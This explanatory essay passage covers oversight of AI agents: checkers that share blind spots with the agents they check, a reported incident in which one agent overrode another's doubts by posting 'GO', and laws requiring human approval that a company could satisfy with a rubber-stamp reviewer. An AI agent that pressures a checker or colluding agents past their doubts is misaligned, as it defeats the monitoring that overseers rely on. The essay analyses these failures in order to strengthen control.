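If the agents that make 50 decisions an hour work around the clock and get 1% wrong, they make 1,200 decisions a day, 12 of them bad. A checker that catches 90% of errors would let through about one a day. But if the checker shares half of the agents' blind spots, as it might if it were a copy of the same model, it would miss six of the 12 and catch 90% of the other six, leaving between six and seven bad decisions a day. A second copy of that checker would miss the same six.

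A company can reduce this problem by using a checker from a different developer, or one with access to different information. It can also have people test the checker with decisions they know to be wrong. A reviewer who has time for 10 decisions an hour could review those the checker flags as doubtful and a small random sample of the rest.

Copies can also lead one another into trouble. In the July incident, one agent overcame another's doubts by posting "GO". A checker that exchanges messages with the agents it supervises could be pressured the same way, so it is safer if it reads their activity without messaging them.

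AI checkers address AI Impacts' argument better than they address Kulveit and colleagues'. They can shorten the time between a mistake and the response to it, possibly to less than a second. But they also take over checking, one of the jobs that made people necessary. An economy where AI did the work and AI checked it could be very safe from accidents and still contain few incentives to serve people.

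### Laws that require human decisions

A government could require that people, rather than machines, make certain decisions, even when machines are faster. This addresses competitive pressure directly, because a company that waits for human approval loses nothing to rivals that must also wait. It doesn't help against rivals in countries without such a law.

Kulveit and colleagues consider rules of this kind useful but temporary, because companies would have strong reasons to get around them. The easiest way would be to employ a person who approves everything. One reviewer spending 72 seconds on each decision could approve all 50 that the agents make every hour, and the company might technically comply with the law.

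European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled on a German agency that calculated credit scores automatically and passed them to lenders. The court held that producing the score could count as the automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, even though someone at the lender formally made the choice. So courts can look past a formal approval, but only after someone brings a case, and this one took years.

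A little evidence suggests that rules can increase scrutiny. Some open-source projects now allow AI-written changes only if contributors disclose the AI's role and a person takes responsibility. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), research has linked such policies to more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review. But this may be because the projects that adopt them are the ones that already cared most about review.

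A law would be harder to evade if it limited how many decisions one person could approve in an hour, as some countries limit how long a lorry driver can work without a break. With a limit of 10, the company in the example would have to employ five reviewers or slow its agents down. Applying the limit to every insurance claim would be expensive, but it makes more sense for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as cutting off a town's electricity, where an hour's delay usually does much less harm than a mistake.

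Such a law would do little to help the ship under attack, because a person can't study a decision that has to be made within 17 seconds. People could still decide beforehand what the ship may shoot at and where it may sail with its automatic defences switched on. Rival navies would have to agree on those limits, or each would worry that its restraint left it at a disadvantage.
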